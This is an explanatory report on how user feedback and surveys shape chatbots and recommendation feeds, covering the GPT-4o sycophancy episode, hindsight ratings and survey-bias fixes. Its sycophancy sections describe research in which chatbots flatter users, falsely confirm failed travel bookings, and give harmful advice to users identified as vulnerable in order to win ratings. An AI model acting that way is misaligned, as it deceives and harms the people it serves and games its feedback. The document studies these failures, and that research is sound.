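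In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem.

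The first account describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the second describes them as an additional reward in this update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way. Neither account reports training the same update without them, which would have shown how much of the flattery they caused.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

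The A/B test was a poor way to find this problem, because thumbs ratings were among its main measures and had also helped to train the model. Meta's test of its survey model had the same weakness. The expert testers' doubts were more informative because they didn't depend on how much users liked the replies.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't explain in either account how it would measure that.

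### Training on simulated users

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that effect in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users played by language models. They then trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, and repeated this with new conversations. The conversations covered four kinds of use, including personal advice and travel bookings.

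Within a few rounds, the model learned to get good ratings in ways that would harm real people. In the travel conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the simulated customer couldn't see this. Customers tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the failure, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. A real customer might give a thumbs-up and discover only much later, at the airport, that the chatbot had lied about the booking.

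Anyone could fall for a false booking confirmation, but only some people would reward a chatbot for bad personal advice. The researchers therefore also ran a test in which just 2% of the simulated users rewarded such advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful advice, while still treating most of the others properly.

This kind of behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users get bad replies, someone who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of not seeing any. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

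The simulation made susceptible users easier to identify than they would be in practice. The researchers had asked for background details implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users don't come with such descriptions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

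### What flattering advice does to people

Before studying real people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time on average.

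The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

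| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had approved. People still rated the approving replies higher. They often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair, which suggests that many didn't notice the flattery.

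One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human. People trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but that belief made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of the dispute. Labelling a reply as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, we can't tell whether approval made people more sure of themselves or disapproval made them less sure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the instructions for the two chatbots that discussed people's own conflicts. One treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable",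 and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably done little wrong and had good reason to give the disapproving chatbot a low rating.

The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence that ratings can reward bad advice, because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. But the participants had nothing at stake, and the forum's judgment reflects its users' norms.

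### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with Claude were undermining people's judgment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by the risk that users would come to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude confirmed users' unfounded beliefs that people were conspiring against them.

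To compare these signs with ratings, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had come to believe something false | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs | Much lower |
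| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

In conversations with low ratings, people often expressed regret. Some, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and then felt that it didn't sound like them. The method partly explains these low ratings, since the researchers used regret to identify such cases. The contrast with false beliefs is still informative, because people can give a thumbs-down for harm they have noticed, while someone who now believes a false story has no reason to complain.

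The people who rated these conversations chose to do so and may differ from other users. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated more careful replies. People might be more grateful for help with a breakup than with a spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot writes, but the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area.

Training on human preferences doesn't have to reproduce this pattern. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They invented 360 conversations likely to lead to risky replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. This neither raised nor lowered the share of risky replies by much, although users' ratings might suggest it would raise it.

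### How much of the flattery comes from ratings?

User ratings also contain a lot of useful information. As OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone whose program still doesn't run, or who asked for a short summary and got three pages, can report the problem immediately. A preference for agreement can be reasonable too, because users are often right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate justified agreement from flattery in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three large datasets in which people chose between replies, using a language model to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

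| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral claims, they chose the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, people chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often for such claims.

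Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. That seems right, but a weak preference can still matter. In the worked example above, a 60% preference for agreement was enough to raise the share of replies that agreed with a mistake from 20% to 65%. A weak preference is reassuring only if training doesn't optimize for it too strongly or if other rewards counteract it.

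Models can also become sycophantic before they learn from anyone's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. After learning to imitate example replies, the models scored at least 92% as high on three sycophancy tests as they did after later training on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model, OLMo 3, went from 82% to 94% on echoing users' opinions in a still later stage, which rewarded answers that software can check.

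These results suggest that a company could stop using ratings and still have a sycophantic chatbot. They don't rule out OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o, though, because the three models learned from pairs of replies, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by their own users.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily prevent inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI grader that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained other versions to do the opposite. The models trained for those qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the others. The researchers chose qualities that seemed likely to encourage agreement, so a typical grader might have a smaller effect.

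Memory of a user can increase a chatbot's agreement with that user without further training. Across 14 models, adding a short description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Companies train chatbots to do more than please users. In May 2025, OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety, consistency with its published rules, and whether users like the replies among its rewards, but it didn't publish how much each one counts. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that developers now often add training examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

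### Was the user pleased or helped?

A rating is most useful when the user can check the answer before rating it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works, but a person who asks whether they treated their sister badly may have little to go on except the reply. The reply can also change their opinion of how they behaved, and they use that opinion to judge the reply.

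Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot to confirm something they believe, and half of them are right. They can't check the answers, so they give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies that agree with them and 60% of replies that don't. The table compares three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Correct replies | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 50% | 90% |
| Always correct | 100% | 75% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 75% |

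In this example, the chatbot that always agrees gets the best ratings, while the one that is always correct and the one that is always wrong get the same ratings. Checking even 100 replies against a reliable source would tell all three apart. Real ratings are more informative because people notice some errors.

To find out whether a chatbot helped someone, researchers need evidence that its reply can't easily influence. They can check an airline's records to see whether a booking exists. For a quarrel, they could ask people who aren't involved, or find out whether the two sides made up. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after they read the advice, but not whether they later apologised.

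Evidence on longer-term benefits is less encouraging than users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to wellbeing. In one of them, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Wellbeing is a demanding test, though, since a chatbot can be useful without improving it, for example by helping someone finish a tax return.

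## Which changes to surveys help, and what do they leave unsolved?

If a chatbot falsely confirms a flight booking, the traveller can't give a useful rating until they find out the booking doesn't exist. One remedy is to survey them later.

### Asking once the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting customers learn how a purchase turned out before they rate a shopping chatbot. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation partly reflects the customer's guess about the outcome, which a chatbot can make more optimistic without improving the purchase. If customers know the outcome before they rate, the chatbot no longer benefits from making false promises.

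Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people make bad purchases just to train a chatbot. The researchers therefore simulated the outcomes:

1. A language model playing a customer asks the chatbot about three products, then buys one or none. Only the chatbot can see the products' features.
2. A language model works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted.
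3. The simulated customer compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot's replies more like those in the preferred conversations.

They trained a second chatbot on ratings given before the outcome. In a test with 200 people, half used each chatbot. Each participant had a requirement to meet and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met it. The researchers also scored each decision: −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

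| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

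Shopping suits this method because it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. But people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so a chatbot could wrongly talk someone out of a good product without being rated lower for it. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

The simulated outcomes can also be wrong. The researchers consider this tolerable because the chatbot can't influence the errors. If one television in five breaks in the simulation but fewer do in reality, praising the television still won't raise the rating. This removes the reward for flattery, but the chatbot could still learn to steer people away from good televisions.

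Delayed survey questions work best for practical videos and whole sessions. A week after someone watches a plumbing video, a platform could ask whether the tap still drips. An evening of short clips has no such outcome, and by the next day a viewer may not remember a particular clip well enough to rate it, so it makes more sense to ask about the evening as a whole.

A platform could also use a few late answers to correct many early ones. Suppose it collects 2,000 next-day answers, 100 for each of 20 kinds of video. Crash videos average 4.3 when people rate them immediately and 3.2 the next day, while cookery videos average 4.2 and 4.1. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 100 answers is typically off by about 0.1, so the drop for crash videos is real, but the drop for cookery videos may be chance. The platform could then lower its predictions for crash videos by about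 a point, although it still wouldn't know which crash videos people come to regret.

### Paying people to answer

Fewer people will probably answer a question sent the next day than one that appears on the screen, and missing answers are already a problem. In January 2026, Meta listed sparse data and bias among the challenges it was still tackling. Propensity weighting can correct only for differences that a platform can observe, but paying a random group of people to answer can reveal some of the differences it can't.

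Dutz and colleagues explain how offering people different amounts of money to answer a survey can show whether those who reply differ from those who don't. Two randomly chosen groups should hold the same opinions on average, but more people reply in the group offered more money. If the two groups' answers then differ, the difference must come from who replied.

Suppose a platform surveys two groups of 10,000 users and offers to pay only one group for answering. In the unpaid group, 200 people answer and 164 (82%) are satisfied. In the paid group, 1,000 answer and 700 (70%) are satisfied. If everyone who answers for nothing would also answer for money, and payment doesn't change what people say, then 536 of the extra 800 people (67%) are satisfied. That means people who answer only for money are less satisfied than those who answer for nothing. But 9,000 people in the paid group still haven't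 answered, so the share of the whole group who are satisfied could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, and the unpaid survey's 82% could be too high or too low.

Reluctant people who answer a survey for money do not necessarily resemble those who never answer. In the Norwegian employment survey, higher payments attracted people even less like the non-participants, while reminders changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues conclude that some non-participants had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never noticed it. A model that allowed for both groups gave estimates closer to the official records than existing methods did. Apps have the same two groups, since some users close a survey and others scroll past without seeing it.

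The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute points out that randomising the payments doesn't have to cost more, because a survey team can randomly distribute money it would have spent anyway. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a method that needs less data and uses follow-up instead of randomised payments.

But payment may not persuade many people to respond. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes an emailed survey of researchers in which payment and two reminders raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%. Payment could also lead people to rate the company that pays them more favourably. The Norwegian researchers found no sign that payments changed people's answers, but their questions were about work, not the organisation running the survey.

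### Keeping one survey for checking

Even if every user answered a survey, the answers would become somewhat less useful as a measure of satisfaction once a platform trained on them. One remedy is to use different surveys for training and for checking the results.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four ways a platform can use a measure. It can put the measure in the ranking formula, use it to decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two, set it as a team's goal for the next 6 to 12 months, or make it a goal for the whole company. A platform could rank videos by predicted answers to "Does this match your interests?" and decide which changes to launch by asking other users the next day whether their visit was worthwhile. The second survey might then show whether the model had learned to favour familiar topics over valuable ones.

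A platform that sets aside half of its survey answers for checking has only half left to train on, which is a problem when answers are scarce. The question used for checking also has to differ from the one used for training, because new answers to the same question would have the same faults.

The checking survey can become a target even if no model trains on it. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a feed that are all equally good and launches the one with the best survey score. By chance alone, the winner will look about 1.5 standard errors better than average. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes how to solve this by choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its effect with the rest. In this example, the second measurement would show no improvement on average. Splitting the data doesn't fix a flawed survey question, though.

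### Finding faults at Pinterest

According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Pinterest asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "personal relevance", and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and diagnose problems, as well as to improve its recommendations. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* lists in-app surveys as one of two main sources of non-engagement signals. The other is independent assessment of content quality, usually by people who label the content by hand.

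Finding a fault in a ranking model requires much less from a survey than training the model does, because the platform only has to compare average answers rather than predict an answer for every user and image. Suppose a new model leaves relevance unchanged overall but lowers it from 80% to 77% among people looking for recipes. About 2,900 answers from recipe users of each version would usually be enough to detect the drop. Staff could then look at what those users had seen, without relying on a prediction model that could add its own errors.

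The institute gives no figures for how often Pinterest's surveys have stopped a launch or led to a fix. If Pinterest also optimises for the qualities it asks about, its evaluations have the same weakness as Meta's test of its interest model.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Another approach is to rely less on surveys and make better use of behavioural data, which is far more plentiful. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable that affects everything a user does. They choose one action, called the anchor, whose meaning they think they know, and use it to work out what the other actions mean.

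They tried this on Twitter's notifications, with three days of data covering millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody who clicked it valued the notification. Here is a simplified version of the calculation, with made-up numbers:

1. *Opening.* Users open 4% of notifications that Twitter picks at random and 10% of those its software selects. The researchers assumed that users value none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. Users must then open 16% of the notifications they value, since the average of 4% and 16% is 10%. So 80% of the selected notifications that users open are valued.
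2. *The anchor.* Users click "See less often" on 1.5% of the notifications they open. All these clicks must come from the 20% that they don't value, so the rate for those is 7.5%.
3. *Replying.* Among opened notifications that get a reply, only 0.6% also get a "See less often". Dividing 0.6 by 7.5 gives 8%, so users value the other 92%.

Besides a trustworthy anchor, the calculation needs two assumptions to hold. A click on "See less often" must mean the same thing whether or not the user opened the notification first. And when users open a notification they don't value, those who reply must be as likely to click "See less often" as those who don't. Suppose some people reply in anger and would rather keep arguing, so they click the button only half as often. Users would then actually value 84% of the notifications they replied to, instead of 92%. Milli and colleagues give angry replies as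 an example of engagement without value, yet they estimate that users valued 93% of the notifications they replied to.

The results also depend heavily on which links between actions the model includes. Users often open a notification to see what it is before they click "See less often". An earlier version of the model left out this link and treated opening a notification as a bad sign.

| Action | Estimated chance of value, without the link | With the link |
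|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification in the app | 32% | 65% |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |
| Staying for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The starting assumption was 50%, so each of these actions is a good sign in the second version. That seems more sensible, but the researchers judged the model partly by whether its results matched their expectations, and then used those results as evidence for it. They also warn that if Twitter's software had been selecting notifications for clicks, users might open more of them for reasons other than their value. Engagement would then shape the estimate of value from the start.

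The method replaces weights that staff would otherwise set by hand, and it can learn from combinations of actions. It doesn't remove the need for surveys. Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether the inferred value predicts what people say they value, but they didn't report doing so.

### Small groups that think at length

People answer most survey questions in a few seconds, which is too little time to weigh an evening's enjoyment against lost sleep. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms could have small groups of users deliberate at length about what a recommendation system should aim for, then apply the results to everyone.

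A group could look at real viewing records, hear from sleep researchers and creators, and debate whether a feed should change after midnight. This comes closer than a pop-up question to finding out what people would want if they were well informed. But the group would produce principles, and the platform would still need a way to decide which videos satisfy them.

The institute presents deliberation as an option but reports no trial of it, so we don't know whether it would lead to better feeds. A random group of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and those willing to give up several weekends may differ from other users. Confident speakers can also sway the rest of the group. A platform could test for this by giving several groups the same material and seeing whether they reach similar conclusions. Even if they did, users who hadn't taken part might reject the result,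 and it isn't obvious that the panel's opinion should overrule theirs.

### Holding some users back for a year

Some effects take too long to show up in a normal test. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

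*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that platforms keep a group of users on an unchanged version of the product for at least 12 months, and start a new group each year. The platform would compare these users with everyone else on retention, survey answers and measures such as wellbeing, and publish the results. Users in the group would receive only changes meant to prevent immediate harm, such as a worsening eating disorder. The group would include extra people at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users, so that averages don't hide harm to them.

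A company could cheat by neglecting the old version, for example by no longer retraining the software that judges relevance. The held-back users' feeds would then get worse, and the new version would look like a success. Moehring and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to inspect both versions.

The size of a platform also limits which effects a survey can detect. If a platform with a million users withholds ranking changes from 1% of them and 2% of that group answers a survey, it gets 200 answers, enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. At the same rates, a platform with three billion users could detect an effect of 0.004. Ranking changes usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05, so the smaller platform would probably miss the effect of a single change, though the combined effect of a year's changes may be larger.

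These experiments also compare a product only with its own past. If a feed keeps people up too late at both the start and the end of the year, the two groups will give similar answers.

### Surveys run by outsiders

A company that runs its own surveys chooses the questions and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can ask about regret or loss of self-control without the company's permission, and regulators in Britain and Australia already run regular surveys about people's experiences online. Outsiders can also survey people who have deleted an app. But they usually don't know what each person watched, so they may find that regret has risen without being able to explain why.

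Researchers can get both kinds of information by running their own service. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a news service funded by the US National Science Foundation. Since January 2025, it has emailed subscribers personalised selections of Associated Press articles. The subscribers have agreed to take part in research, so academics can give them different recommendation systems and survey them about the results, which is rarely possible on a commercial platform.

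Although POPROX is independent, it needs subscribers to stay, so its team has to think about engagement and retention, as companies do. When it launched, it had too little data on its own readers to train a model, so the team used one trained on another news dataset. That model uses only headlines, and the team suspects that it favours some topics. Higley and colleagues still judge the recommendations largely by trying them out themselves, which they don't find entirely satisfactory.

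Researchers could use POPROX to test whether readers' answers to a survey question about a news article predict what they think of it a week later. It can't show much about losing control on TikTok, because a daily newsletter doesn't have an endless feed.

### Who would pay for better surveys?

The table compares the costs of these changes. Some of the waiting times are rough guesses.

| Change | Wait for a result | Main limit on the data |
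|---|---|---|
| Asking once the outcome is known | A day to several months | Few replies and fading memories |
| Paying people to answer | About a month in Norway | Most people may still not reply |
| Separate survey for checking | One or two weeks | Fewer answers left for training |
| Anchored model | Days | Results depend on untested assumptions |
| Deliberating group | Weeks or months | A few dozen people |
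| Holding users back | At least a year | Too noisy on small platforms |
| Outside survey | Weeks | No record of what people saw |

The largest companies are probably deterred less by the cost of surveys than by the possibility that the results may favor a change that lowers their income. Paying 5,000 people $10 each costs $50,000, a negligible amount for Meta. Moehring and colleagues write that platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, just as investors reward the companies. A team whose bonus depends on this quarter's sessions has little reason to start a test that ends next year and may show that its last launch was a mistake. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms don't withhold changes from a comparison group of users for longer than a quarter.

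It finds more promising designs at companies that don't depend entirely on advertising, such as Hinge and LinkedIn, where some users pay. Subscriptions give a company a reason to care whether users stay satisfied, though people also keep paying out of habit.

Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to publish the measures they use to judge their product teams. If those measures tracked only engagement, outsiders would know how little the satisfaction surveys counted. A platform could still publish one set of measures and use another, so the researchers want independent auditors to check the published measures as well.
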